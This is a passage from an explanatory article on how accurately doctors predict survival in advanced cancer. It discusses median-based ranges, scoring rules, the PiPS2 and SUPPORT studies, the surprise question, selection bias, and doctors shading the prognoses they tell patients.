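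Survival times overlap a good deal even between patients at very different risk. If one patient's hazard is always θ times another's, the first has a 1/(1 + θ) chance of living longer. Henderson and Keiding compared a patient at higher risk than 90% of the group with one at lower risk than 90% of it. The high-risk patient's hazard was 4.2 times the other's, which still left a 19% chance of living longer.

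The two stomach cancer patients in Haider and colleagues' paper show what narrowing one patient's survival distribution would look like, but two examples are too few to tell how often that happens.

Better evidence comes from Stockler and colleagues' study of 102 Australian patients. The group's survival curve was very close to a constant-hazard curve with a median of 12 months. If the oncologists had estimated 12 months for every patient, about 46% of patients should have lived between half and double the estimate. With their actual estimates, 61% did, so the oncologists knew something about individual patients that the group's curve did not contain. But only 5% of the patients died within a month of the predicted date, and more than half of the variation in survival remained unexplained.

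### Ranges built from the median

If a single date will usually be wrong, a doctor can give a range instead. Henderson and Keiding suggest splitting the future into three periods in which death is equally likely. A doctor would tell a typical lung cancer patient that, of 90 people in the same position, 30 will die within four months, 30 between four and 11 months, and 30 after that. The doctor would add that she doesn't know which group the patient belongs to.

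Stockler and colleagues propose a method that needs only one number and some mental arithmetic. With a constant hazard, the median works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Half the patients are alive after one median, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Doctors can therefore multiply the median to get a range. The current version of the method, as Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, describe it, has four multiples:

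- About 10% of patients die within a quarter of the median (the worst case).
- About half live between half the median and double the median (the typical case).
- About 10% live at least three times the median (the best case).

If median survival is 12 months, the worst case is less than three months, the typical case is six months to two years, and the best case is three years or more. The range is wider above the median than below it because survival times are skewed.

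Researchers have tested these multiples against oncologists' estimates in several groups. The table shows Stockler's group, 114 patients with various advanced cancers, 152 patients in a stomach cancer trial, and 222 patients whose oncologists used a web tool to calculate the ranges. The first row shows the results expected if the hazard were constant and every estimate were the true median.

| Group | Within a third | Half to double | A quarter or less | Three times or more |
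|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 24% | 46% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Stockler and colleagues | 29% | 61% | 4% (a sixth or less) | 6% (at least three to four times) |
| Various advanced cancers | 29% | 63% | 6% | 14% |
| Stomach cancer trial | 29% | 57% | 9% | 12% |
| Web tool | 27% | 51% | 7% | 13% |

In every group, fewer than a third of the single estimates were accurate, but the ranges made from them held up well. Fewer patients died very early than a constant hazard implies, probably because oncologists were seeing people fit enough to be considered for treatment. This is why a quarter of the median works for the worst case here. Under a constant hazard, 10% of patients would be dead by about a sixth of the median, the figure Stockler and colleagues originally suggested.

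Patients mostly welcomed the ranges. Of 146 who answered a questionnaire about the web tool, 91% found the information helpful, although 40% found it upsetting.

The method accounts for the spread of survival times around the median, but it doesn't correct a biased estimate of that median. When applied to the true median, the multiples fit these dying patients well. In Chicago, the true median was 24 days, which gives a typical range of 12 to 48 days, and White and colleagues list the actual middle half as 12 to 58. In a British hospice study in the same review, the median was 14 days and the middle half of patients lived 7 to 28 days, exactly half to double the median. But the Chicago doctors' median estimate was 77 days, which would have given a range of about 38 to 154 days, and most patients died before day 38.

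### Treatments that work for years in some patients

The multiples also depend on the shape of the survival curve. Immunotherapy, which helps the patient's immune system attack a tumour, has changed that shape for melanoma, a skin cancer. Smith-Uffen and colleagues collected 15 trials of newer melanoma drugs, with 8,025 patients in total. They read the survival times from the published curves, so doctors' errors could not affect the results. They counted a multiple as accurate if the survival time it gave was within about a third of the time on the curve.

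Ten of the immunotherapy groups had been followed long enough for half the patients to die. A quarter of the median survival time accurately estimated the worst case in none of them, and half the median accurately estimated the lower end of the typical range in three. Every inaccurate estimate was too long. But for targeted drugs, which block a particular fault in the tumour cells, a quarter of the median accurately estimated the worst case in four groups out of five.

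The quarter rule was least accurate for combinations of two immunotherapy drugs, where its worst case was far too optimistic. Only one combination group had a known median, 73 months, which gives a worst case of about 18 months. On average across the five combination groups, 10% of patients had died within 3.9 months and a quarter within 13.4 months.

The rule fails because these drugs work for years in some patients and hardly at all in others. Long responses raise the median a lot, while the patients whom the drugs don't help die about as soon as before. The median also becomes unstable when a survival curve flattens out near 50%. Patients on a single immunotherapy drug had an average median of 36.5 months, half that of the combination, even though the shares alive differed by eight percentage points at most: 73% on the single drug and 77% on the combination after one year, 58% and 64%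 after two, and 43% and 51% after five.

Smaller fractions fit the early deaths better. A sixth of the median was accurate in 60% of the immunotherapy groups, and a third of the median in 90%. But Smith-Uffen and colleagues chose these fractions after seeing the data, so they still need testing on other trials. The best case is untested, because no group was followed until only 10% of its patients were alive. Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest that doctors instead tell these patients what percentage of people are alive after one, two and five years.

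Lung cancer trials show that you can't tell from the median alone when the multiples will fail. *Scenarios for Survival from Randomized Trials of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* covers 18 trials with 14,515 patients. The typical median was 18 months for immunotherapy with chemotherapy and 17 months for immunotherapy alone. The quarter rule was accurate in seven of the 13 groups that had both treatments, but in one of the nine groups that had immunotherapy alone. Half the median was accurate in all 13 groups that had both and in three of the other nine.

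### Gould's eight months

The title of the lung cancer study ends with "The Median Is Not the Message", an allusion to an essay by the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould. In July 1982, Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually linked to asbestos. He read at Harvard's medical library that the disease was incurable, with a median survival of eight months. His 1985 essay, *The Median Isn't the Message*, explains why thinking about that figure relieved him.

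He suspected that most people would take it to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months". He thought this mistake came from treating the average as real and the variation around it as noise. To an evolutionary biologist, variation is what exists, and means and medians are abstractions from it. So he asked where in the distribution he was likely to be. Half of all patients live longer than the median, and his chances of being in that half were better because he was young, his doctors had found the disease fairly early, and he would get excellent treatment.

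He then considered the shape of the distribution. Half of the survival times had to fall between zero and eight months, but the rest could extend for years. He checked and found a small tail of patients who had lived several years beyond the median. He added that a distribution applies only to the conditions that produced it, and he was about to receive an experimental treatment that might produce a different one.

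According to The Society Pages, Gould lived another 20 years and died of a different cancer.

His reasoning about the median is sound, and Stockler's multiples apply it. His survival is weaker evidence than readers may assume, because patients who reason the same way but die within months don't publish essays. He also believed that a positive attitude lengthens life, but he gave no figures.

Gould's case is still informative about the tail. If every patient had the same constant hazard and a median survival of eight months, 20 years would be 30 half-lives, and the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a billion. Luck alone is not a believable explanation. Gould's prospects were much more likely different from the start, because of the stage of his disease, the treatment or something nobody measured. An extreme outlier is often a sign that a forecaster has put two kinds of patient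 into one group.

### What each treatment of outliers hides

Researchers who analyse survival data must decide how much such patients should count. The ten patients from the opening example show how much the choice matters. Suppose G eventually lives 20 months. The table gives the group's average survival by five methods, first if J lives 30 months and then if J lives 12 years.

| Method | J lives 30 months | J lives 12 years |
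|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 months | 21.4 months |
| Median | 6 months | 6 months |
| Average of logarithms, converted back to months | 6.4 months | 7.5 months |
| Mean without the shortest and longest survival | 8.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Mean with survival capped at 24 months | 9.4 months | 9.4 months |

The mean more than doubles because of one patient. Squaring the errors gives such patients even more influence, so Yuan (2008), in *Prediction Performance of Survival Models*, prefers to score predictions by absolute error. The choice of score also changes which prediction is best. If the hazard is constant and median survival is 12 months, a doctor should predict about 17 months to minimise squared error, 12 months to minimise absolute error, and 16 months to have the best chance of being within a third of the actual survival time. Researchers can't fairly fault doctors for choosing the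 wrong one if they didn't tell them how the estimates would be scored.

**Medians.** The median doesn't depend on how long the longest survivors live, which is both its advantage and its weakness. In the second column, J accounts for two thirds of all the months the group lived, yet the median doesn't change. This matters to anyone who pays for care. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* describes Dutch patients who qualified for a special care package because a doctor expected them to live less than 90 days. Their median survival was 15 days, and almost 88% died within three months, as expected. Yet most of the nearly 440 million euros spent over six years went on a small minority who lived much longer, so a budget based on the median patient would have been far too small.

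Taking logarithms of predicted and actual survival times measures errors as ratios, so a few very early deaths can't inflate the average as much as they did in Chicago. Yuan compares a patient who was expected to live ten years and lived nine with one who was expected to live two years and lived one. Both predictions are off by one year, but the second seems worse, and its error is larger on a logarithmic scale. However, logarithms hide the absolute size of an error, so predicting one day for a patient who lives six days counts the same as predicting two years for a patient who lives twelve. The method also fails when a patient dies on the day of the prediction, because zero has no logarithm.

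Trimming, or dropping the most extreme patients, makes an average stable, but doctors can't use that average at the bedside because nobody knows beforehand which patients the researchers will drop. Trimming also removes the cases a forecaster could learn most from. Researchers sometimes trim without meaning to, as when the comparison from the North American radiotherapy trial left out patients who were still alive.

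Capping keeps the long survivors in the data but stops counting their time at some limit. In a version Yuan describes, a prediction has no error if both it and the actual survival are beyond the limit. With a limit of five years, a doctor who predicts six years for a patient who lives 25 gets a perfect score. Capping is defensible because doctors and patients often need accuracy most when death is near, and once a prediction is far too long, making it longer hardly matters. In Henderson's example, which Yuan repeats, if a patient lives one month, a prediction of 20 years should count as only slightly worse than one of 15.

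A cap can also make forecasts look better than they are. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models to predict cancer patients' survival from written descriptions. For breast cancer patients in one American hospital network, a language model had a smaller average error than a statistical model trained on such patients. But more than half of those patients were still alive after 20 years, so the researchers had to use estimated survival times for them, and most of those estimates reached the cap. They warn that this pushed the measured error towards its minimum, so the language model's smaller error is weak evidence that it predicts better. It was worse than the trained model at ranking the same patients.

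**A separate group.** Instead of shrinking the influence of long survivors, a statistician can model them as a different kind of patient. In a mixture-cure model, a share c of the patients is effectively cured, and the rest have an ordinary survival curve S₀:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S₀(t)

The melanoma drug ipilimumab, an early immunotherapy, shows why this helps. *Development of ipilimumab* lists a trial of 155 previously treated patients with a median survival of 10.2 months. If their risk of death had been constant, that median would imply that 9% were alive after three years, 4% after four and 2% after five. The actual figures were 23%, 20% and 18%. If instead 18% of the patients were cured and the rest had a constant risk of death with a median survival of 7.5 months, the overall median would still be 10.2 months, but the predicted shares alive would be 21%, 19% and 18%.

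This fits far better, but it doesn't help predict which group a new patient will be in. And "cured" is an inference from a flat stretch of the curve, where few patients remain under observation. *The Predicted Impact of Ipilimumab Usage on Survival* analyses another ipilimumab trial, in which the curve was flat from about a year and a half until the trial ended at 4.6 years. The analysis had to fit the curve in three separate parts and use longer studies to estimate survival after that.

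Different assumptions about the tail of a survival curve can fit the same data. *Long-term Survival and Cost-effectiveness Associated With Axicabtagene Ciloleucel vs Chemotherapy* fits five models to the published curves for a lymphoma treatment. One counts everyone alive at the end of the trial as cured, while another counts only those who were also still responding to treatment. For a liver cancer treatment, *Cost-effectiveness of tremelimumab plus durvalumab versus sorafenib for unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma* compares several curves that all fit five years of observations acceptably but diverge afterwards, so the observations can't show which curve is right.

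## Asking how likely instead of how long

A doctor who has to name a single date will usually miss, even if she knows the patient's survival curve exactly. If someone else names the date, she only has to give the chance that the patient will live that long. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* reports how the same people did at both tasks in the second Prognosis in Palliative Care Study (PiPS2). Between 2016 and 2018, the researchers recruited 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales, half of whom died within 45 days. A doctor and a nurse made separate predictions for each patient, mainly to provide a benchmark for prognostic tools. About 431 doctors and 777 nurses took part, most of them specialists in palliative care.

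Each of them first chose between "days" (less than two weeks), "weeks" (two to seven weeks) and "months" (two months or more). They then chose one of ten narrower bands, from a week or less to more than 12 weeks. Finally, they estimated the chance that the patient would be alive after 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days.

### Same doctors, different verdicts

The doctors chose the right band out of ten for 32% of patients. Answering "more than 12 weeks" every time would have been right for 35%. When they chose one of the nine shorter bands, they were right only 17% of the time.

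They did much better on the broad question of whether a patient would live for days, weeks or months. If the doctor and nurse disagreed, they discussed the patient and settled on one answer. These joint answers were right for 62% of patients. The paper compares this with the 33% expected from choosing at random, but answering "months" every time would have been right for 45%.

A change in scoring can have the same effect without any change in the question. The doctors placed 335 patients in the three shortest bands, which together cover the first three weeks. They chose the exact band for 39% of these patients, but 77% of them did die within three weeks. (The paper's text gives 67%, which leaves out 31 patients who outlived the band chosen for them but still died within the three weeks.)

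The doctors' probability estimates were very close to the truth on average.

| Days ahead | Doctors' average estimate | Patients still alive | Doctors' Brier score | Doctors' skill score | Nurses' skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 90.6% | 94.1% | 0.036 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 0.129 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
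| 30 | 58.2% | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 43.1% | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The doctors' two kinds of answer erred in opposite directions. Of the patients they placed in one of the eight middle bands, 51% died before the band began and 39% outlived it, so the time estimates were somewhat too long. But the average probability of survival they gave was slightly too low at all six dates. Grace and colleagues found a similar inconsistency when they asked AI researchers two logically equivalent questions.

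Accurate averages don't show that the doctors judged individual patients well. The PiPS2 researchers make this point and suggest that the averages may illustrate the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people's errors cancel out.

### Correcting the published index

The skill scores in the table do test individual forecasts. They do not appear in the paper, and are a recalculation from its Brier scores and survival figures. The paper has its own index, which its text defines in the same way as a skill score. However, the printed values match a different calculation, in which the Brier score is divided by b, the share of patients still alive, rather than by b(1 − b). At 30 days, b was 0.603, so the two calculations are:

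Printed index = 1 − 0.169 / 0.603 = 0.72

Skill score = 1 − 0.169 / (0.603 × 0.397) = 0.29

The doctors' squared error was therefore 29% smaller than that of someone who gave every patient a 60.3% chance. That is useful skill, but far less than a reader would infer from 0.72. With the wrong divisor, a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets an index of b. At one day that would be 0.975, almost the same as the 0.984 printed for the doctors.

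The error also exaggerates how quickly the doctors' accuracy falls. The printed index drops from 0.98 at one day to 0.58 at 60 days, while the skill score starts at 0.34, peaks at one week and ends at 0.25. The one-day skill score is the least certain because only about 46 patients died that soon. The paper's confidence interval for the one-day Brier score corresponds to a skill score between 0.18 and 0.47.

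Whether doctors or nurses looked better depended on the question. Doctors had higher skill scores at every date, but nurses chose the right narrow band for 33.5% of patients, slightly more often than doctors did.

### Accurate averages in SUPPORT

Zhong and Lynn had reported equally accurate averages much earlier, in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*. They were replying to an article by Lamont and Christakis, who argued that doctors make large and mostly optimistic errors. Zhong and Lynn used records of 1,757 SUPPORT patients, all in hospital with advanced colon cancer, advanced lung cancer, or cancer with multiple organ failure. For each patient, one of 484 doctors had estimated the chance of surviving two months and the chance of surviving six.

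At both dates, the doctors' mean estimate was almost identical to the share of patients who survived. Within each of the three diagnoses, it was within 9% of actual survival, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Zhong and Lynn also compared the doctors' estimates with those of a statistical model. When the two differed substantially, the doctor's estimate was as likely to be lower as higher.

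They suggested three reasons why their results differed from the earlier ones:

- Doctors may make proportionately larger errors when all the patients are very close to death, as in studies of hospice admissions.
- Doctors may be better at judging the risk of death by a given date than at judging when death will come.
- Patients in hospital, or patients with these three conditions, may be easier to predict.

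Zhong and Lynn could not test the second explanation, because the SUPPORT researchers never asked doctors how long a patient would live. PiPS2 provides some evidence for that explanation. Its patients were also close to death, yet doctors' average probabilities were accurate while their time estimates tended to be too long.

But the bias in the PiPS2 time estimates was mild, far smaller than the threefold overestimate for cancer patients in Chicago. Both studies asked doctors how long patients would live, so changing the question can't explain the difference. Much of the Chicago bias probably came from who made the predictions and for which patients. The Chicago researchers questioned the doctors who had referred patients to hospices, while most of the PiPS2 doctors worked in palliative care.

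The SUPPORT averages could also hide large errors about individual patients, but separate evidence suggests the doctors could at least judge which patients were more likely to survive. White and colleagues list three studies, two of them based on SUPPORT, in which clinicians estimated patients' chances of surviving six months. The c-statistics ranged from 0.74 to 0.78.

White and colleagues suggest that probability estimates may be slightly more accurate than time estimates. The c-statistics support this only weakly, because most of the figures for time estimates in their review are differences in days or percentages correct, which measure something else. The c-statistics that researchers have calculated for time estimates overlap with those for probability estimates. They range from 0.58 to 0.78 in the recent studies in *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*,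 and the Korean oncologists reached 0.82.

### A comparison with two scoring rules

Hui, Kilgore and colleagues (2011) compared the two formats in *The Accuracy of Probabilistic Versus Temporal Clinician Prediction of Survival*. Eight doctors and 20 nurses made predictions for 151 patients with advanced cancer on the day each patient entered an acute palliative care unit. They estimated how many days the patient would live, and the chance that the patient would be alive at seven points from 24 hours to six months after admission.

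Median survival was 12 days. The median time estimate was 14 days for doctors and 20 for nurses, so the doctors were not very optimistic even when they answered in days. Both professions' probability estimates were significantly more accurate than their time estimates. Hui and colleagues warn, however, that they used different criteria for the two formats.

They counted a probability estimate as correct if the clinician gave at least a 70% chance of survival and the patient lived, or at most a 30% chance and the patient died. A later study, *Temporal versus probabilistic approach to survival estimation*, used a similar rule for probabilities and counted time estimates as correct if they were within 33% of actual survival.

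These rules differ greatly in strictness. Suppose a doctor knows only that the patients' median survival is 12 days and that their risk of death stays constant over time, so she gives every patient the same answers. If she says "12 days", about 24% of her estimates will be within a third of the actual survival. The next table shows how she does on the seven probability questions.

| Alive after | Her estimate | Counted as correct |
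|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 94% | 94% |
| 48 hours | 89% | 89% |
| 1 week | 67% | 0% |
| 2 weeks | 45% | 0% |
| 1 month | 18% | 82% |
| 3 months | under 1% | over 99% |
| 6 months | under 1% | over 99% |

On average, about two thirds of her probability estimates count as correct, although she can't tell one patient from another. Most of the correct estimates are for dates so near or so distant that the outcome is hardly in doubt. She also scores worse under this rule for stating her uncertainty honestly. If she said 70% at one week and 30% at two weeks, which she doesn't believe, her scores for those dates would rise from zero to 67% and 55%. With the Brier score, by contrast, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

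In the later study, doctors at two hospitals made new predictions every day until the patient died or went home, and the probability question covered only the next 24 hours. A doctor who gives a 100% chance of survival every day for a patient who dies on the tenth day will be right nine times out of ten. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* describes a study of this type in which time estimates stayed equally accurate over the last 14 days of life, but probability estimates became less accurate. One would expect this if many of the earlier correct predictions were easy.

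### Would you be surprised?

Clinicians answer yes or no to the "surprise question": "Would you be surprised if this patient died within a year?" It is meant to make them consider whether the patient might benefit from palliative care. White and colleagues left it out of their review because the answer gives neither a length of time nor a probability.

Other researchers have scored the answers as predictions anyway. White, Kupeli and colleagues (2017), in *How accurate is the 'Surprise Question' at identifying patients*, collected 25,718 answers. van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues (2022), in *The utility of the surprise question*, compared results across timeframes, patient groups and professions. In the larger review by Gupta and colleagues, the pooled accuracy was 71%. Of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised the clinician, 40% died, compared with 11% of the others.

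An accuracy of 71% is hard to interpret without the death rate. The largest study in that review covered 21,098 hospital patients in Taiwan. Nurses' answers were right for 86.8% of them, but predicting that everyone would survive would have been right for 91.7%. The answers were still informative, because 30% of the patients the nurses flagged died within the year, compared with 5% of the rest. Forecasting a 30% chance of death for flagged patients and 5% for the others gives a skill score of 0.09.

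A study of American dialysis patients shows why "not surprised" is a poor substitute for a prediction of death. For 162 of the 189 patients, the doctors said they would not be surprised if the patient died within a year, and 13 of the 162 did. If their answers are scored as predictions, they were right for 18% of the patients. But a doctor who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of dying may not be surprised by the death.

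Gupta and colleagues conclude that the question works best where death is common. In groups with death rates above 23%, clinicians flagged 83% of the patients who died, compared with 62% in groups with rates below 14%. But they also flagged more of the patients who survived, 44% compared with 26%. Clinicians in the groups with higher death rates seem mainly to have flagged more patients, rather than to have been better at telling who would die.

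### How much of the gain is real

PiPS2 allows a fairer comparison between time estimates and probability estimates, because the doctors' ten-band answers can be converted into probabilities afterwards. Of the 554 patients whom doctors expected to live more than 12 weeks, 79% were alive after eight weeks. The share was 38% among those given seven or eight weeks, and 3% among those given a week or less. Using these shares as the forecasts is a form of recalibration, and it means both formats can be scored with the Brier score.

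The table below gives skill scores, calculated from the paper's counts, for the time bands at four and eight weeks and for the probabilities at 30 and 60 days. The first row treats each band as giving the patient either a 100% or a 0% chance of being alive on that date.

| Doctors' answer | About one month | About two months |
|---|---|---|
| Time band, taken literally | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Probability, as stated | 0.29 | 0.25 |
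| Time band, recalibrated | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Taken literally, the doctors' time estimates were slightly worse than the base rate, but after recalibration they were slightly better than the probabilities. So the doctors' answers in weeks contained about as much information about their patients as their answers in percentages.

The comparison slightly favors the time estimates, because the survival shares come from the same patients and recalibrating the probabilities might raise their scores too. The doctors also chose a time band before giving any probabilities, and may have based the probabilities on it.

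Asking for a probability does help, but mostly by improving calibration. A doctor who gives a 40% chance of surviving two months has already allowed for the patient dying early. If she says "seven or eight weeks" instead, someone needs a record of many similar predictions to work out that the chance is about 38%, and most hospitals don't have one. Comparing 32% of bands correct with nearly perfect averages suggests a much larger gain, but that gain comes from scoring the answers differently, and Hui and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two effects.

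A more precise question about time may also improve calibration. Stockler and colleagues asked oncologists how many months 50% of similar patients would survive, which made clear that they wanted a median. Exactly half of the patients lived at least as long as predicted. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60, the same as in the studies that Glare and colleagues pooled, where the estimates were usually too long. Stockler's oncologists were therefore better calibrated but no better at ranking patients. The wording may not be the whole explanation, because their patients were healthier.

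## Where the bias comes from, and how predictions change outcomes

Stockler's oncologists predicted survival for newly referred patients, while the Chicago doctors predicted it for people who had just entered a hospice. This difference in how patients entered the studies could make one group of doctors look well calibrated and the other too optimistic, even if both were equally good at predicting.

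### Patients who enter a study because they are dying

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients whose condition looks the same to her. A quarter of them will live one month, a quarter four months, a quarter eight months and a quarter 20 months. She estimates six months for each, which is an unbiased median. Within days, the patients with the fastest disease start to get worse, and 40 of the 100 enter a hospice. A researcher then compares the doctor's estimates with actual survival.

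| Actual survival | All patients | Entered the hospice | Did not enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 4 months | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 months | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 20 months | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Estimate of six months too long for | 50% | 85% | 27% |

Median survival in the hospice is one month. If the researcher studies only the hospice patients, the doctor's estimates look six times too long, although she made no systematic error. If he studies only the other patients, her estimates look too short.

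The example works only because the doctor made her estimates before the patients entered the hospice. If asked again afterwards, an unbiased doctor would take the admission into account and say about one month. Christakis and Lamont telephoned the Chicago doctors after admission, and those doctors had made the referrals themselves. So selection can explain their errors only if their information was out of date. Some of it probably was, since the doctors had last examined the patient two weeks earlier on average. Julia Smith notes in her commentary that most patients enter a hospice during rapid physical change, often in a crisis.

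In Chicago, the doctors who had seen the patient most recently were not the most accurate, as they should have been if old information were the main cause of the bias. The average time since the last examination was 19.5 days for accurate estimates, 13.8 days for estimates that were too long and 7.5 days for estimates that were too short. Recent contact did seem to help in one study that White and colleagues reviewed, where nurses who had assessed a patient within the past 24 hours were more accurate than those who had not.

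Another kind of selection made the Chicago doctors look more accurate than they were. The study left out 51 patients who died before the researchers heard about them and 66 who died before the researchers reached the doctor, so it missed many of the shortest survival times. If the doctors had overestimated survival for all 117, including them would have raised the share of overestimates from 63% to 70%. The mild bias in PiPS2 also suggests that nearness to death can't be the whole explanation.

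Optimism can also cause the selection. Doctors say patients should ideally have three months of hospice care, but patients typically get about one. Christakis and Lamont suggest that doctors refer patients late partly because they overestimate how long the patients will live. If so, the most optimistic doctors refer their patients latest, and those patients enter hospice studies with very little time left.

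A doctor may also have the wrong comparison group in mind. In *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, 18% of the predictions were accurate and 59% were too long. The paper suggests that doctors relied partly on an earlier report of a mean survival of five months, whereas the median in the new group was three. The earlier patients were healthier (9.5% had severe additional illness, compared with 18.6% of the new group). But the two survival figures would differ even for identical patients, because one is a mean and the other a median. If the risk of death stays constant over time, a mean of five months corresponds to a median of about three and a half. A doctor who treats a published mean as the typical case will therefore be too optimistic.

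### Doctors who know their patients

Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who knew a patient better were more likely to be wrong. They suggested that a doctor with less contact might predict more accurately because she is less personally invested in the outcome.

Smith agreed, and gave an example from her own practice. She was treating a woman in her 60s for breast cancer that had spread. The woman came into hospital with bleeding from the stomach. Smith thought the problem was reversible and didn't want to frighten her, so she did not discuss resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put her on a ventilator in intensive care. She died soon afterwards. Smith concluded that her own wish to be optimistic had prolonged the woman's dying.

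The Chicago figures do not fit this explanation well. Attachment should make doctors overestimate survival, but Christakis and Lamont quantify an effect on underestimates. Each additional year a doctor had known the patient raised the odds of an underestimate, relative to an accurate estimate, by 12% (confidence interval 2% to 22%). A recent examination also made an underestimate more likely. The paper's text gives no matching figure for overestimates. Perhaps doctors who remember a patient in good health are more struck by the decline, but nobody tested that.

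There is little other evidence that attachment explains the bias. In one of the larger studies in White and colleagues' review, how long clinicians had known the patient made no difference to their accuracy. General optimism doesn't seem to explain the bias either. In the Chicago study, 74% of the doctors described themselves as optimists, and they were about as accurate as the rest.

A better test would be to ask two doctors about the same patient, one who had treated the patient for years and one who knew the patient only from the notes and an examination. The Chicago researchers had only the referring doctor's estimate for each patient, so they could not separate the effect of the relationship from differences between the patients. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years may have a different kind of illness from one who met the doctor last month.

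### Experience without feedback

After adjustment for other characteristics, the most experienced quarter of the Chicago doctors were less likely to err in either direction. Relative to an accurate estimate, their odds of an overestimate were 63% lower than other doctors', and their odds of an underestimate were 78% lower. This looks more like better knowledge than a gloomier outlook, which would have reduced overestimates but increased underestimates.

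Most studies elsewhere do not confirm the benefit. In an abstract for the *38th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, Ramos, Dias and Forte (2018) analysed 2,374 referrals to intensive care in a Brazilian hospital and found that doctors' level of expertise did not affect how well they predicted death.

Experience would help more if doctors could see their own errors. *Attitude and Self-reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists* (Christakis and Iwashyna, 1998) reports a postal survey answered by 697 American specialists in internal medicine. Patients had asked the typical respondent "How long do I have to live?" ten times in the past year. If 70% of a doctor's patients died before the date she predicted, when half should, she would need about 50 recorded predictions to have a four-in-five chance of showing that this was more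 than bad luck. That would take five years at ten predictions a year. The typical cancer specialist in the survey heard the question 100 times a year and could find out in six months, but only by writing the predictions down and checking them later.

Few doctors learn prognosis in medical school. In the same survey, 57% said their training in prognosis had been inadequate, compared with 7% for diagnosis and 6% for treatment. White and colleagues found no evidence-based programme for teaching prognosis in their 2016 review.

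Some of the same researchers then built a short online guide to how expert palliative care doctors weigh signs such as a rapid decline or changes in breathing, and tested it in a randomised trial. In *Online training improves medical students' ability*, White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2020) asked British medical students to estimate the chance that each of a series of hypothetical patients would die within 72 hours. Half of the students then received the guide and spent a median of under three minutes on it before going on to more cases, though they could reopen it while answering.

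Before the training, the students' estimates differed from the experts' by about 17 percentage points on average. Immediately afterwards, the gap was 14.5 points for students with the guide and 18.6 for those without it. Two weeks later, when nobody had the guide, the gaps were 16.9 and 19.2, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The trained students were still better at giving similar answers to repeated cases while distinguishing between different ones.

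The trial measured only whether students agreed with experts, not whether their predictions became more accurate. A computer had generated the patients, so there were no deaths to check against. If the experts were too optimistic, a successful student would have learned to be too optimistic as well. Doctors need a trial in which some of them regularly see how their own past predictions turned out, and researchers compare the doctors' later predictions with dates of death.

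### What doctors believe and what they would say

The estimates in the Chicago study were private, so a patient might have heard something different. Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, used the same telephone interviews to measure this difference for the cancer patients. The interviewer first asked for the doctor's best estimate of how long the patient had to live. Twenty questions and about two minutes later, the interviewer asked what the doctor would tell the patient or family if they insisted on a specific figure.

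The doctors' own median estimate was 75 days, and the median they would have told patients was 90. The patients lived a median of 26 days.

| What the doctor would tell an insistent patient | Share of 300 patients |
|---|---|
| The estimate the doctor believed | 37% |
| A longer estimate | 28% |
| A shorter estimate | 12% |
| No estimate | 23% |

Deliberate shading was therefore the smaller part of the problem. The estimates patients would have heard were 64 days longer than their actual survival, and about 49 of those days came from the doctors' own beliefs. This comparison is rough because the 90-day figure leaves out patients who would have received no estimate. Shading can't explain the optimism in studies that collect doctors' private estimates, but it adds to the error in what patients hear.

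The answers were hypothetical, and some doctors may have forgotten their first figure by the time they gave the second. But forgetting would produce errors in both directions, and 70% of the changed estimates were longer. How long a doctor had known the patient may affect what the doctor says more than what the doctor privately believes. Doctors who would have lengthened their estimate had known the patient for a median of 78 weeks, compared with 32 weeks for those who would have been frank, although the association was weak after adjustment.

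The odds that a doctor would give no figure, rather than a frank one, were more than four times as high if the doctor was less than 50% confident in the estimate. They were nearly three times as high for the most experienced quarter of doctors. Lamont and Christakis suggest that experienced doctors may have learned not to trust such predictions, or may have kept the habits of the 1950s and 1960s, when many of them trained and doctors often hid even a cancer diagnosis.

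Doctors' fear of being judged for a mistake could also explain the silence. Christakis and Iwashyna found that half of the doctors they surveyed thought patients might lose confidence in them after an error in prognosis, and 29% thought colleagues might. Only 17% said they would lose confidence in a colleague who made such an error. The doctors worried much more about errors in diagnosis, after which 88% expected to lose patients' confidence and 81% expected to lose colleagues'. Nine in ten thought doctors should avoid being too specific when giving patients predictions.

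Fear of error should, if anything, make doctors' estimates shorter, because doctors felt more need to account for bad surprises than for good ones. When a patient did unexpectedly badly, 96% felt obliged to explain it to the patient, compared with 67% when a patient did unexpectedly well. Estimates are too long, which fits better with a wish to keep up patients' hopes. Three quarters of the doctors sometimes found it helpful to shade a prognosis towards the positive, and about a third sometimes shaded one towards the negative.

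Avoiding numbers also creates errors. The survey asked how many weeks a patient should have left to be called "terminal". Answers ranged from one week to 75, with one cluster around eight weeks and another around 24. Two doctors who use the word with the same patient could therefore be making very different predictions.

### How a wrong prediction comes true

So far, the patient's death has served as a fixed fact against which to check the prediction. In intensive care, a patient may be alive only because of a ventilator, and the doctor's prediction affects whether the ventilator stays on. A wrong prediction can then make itself come true:

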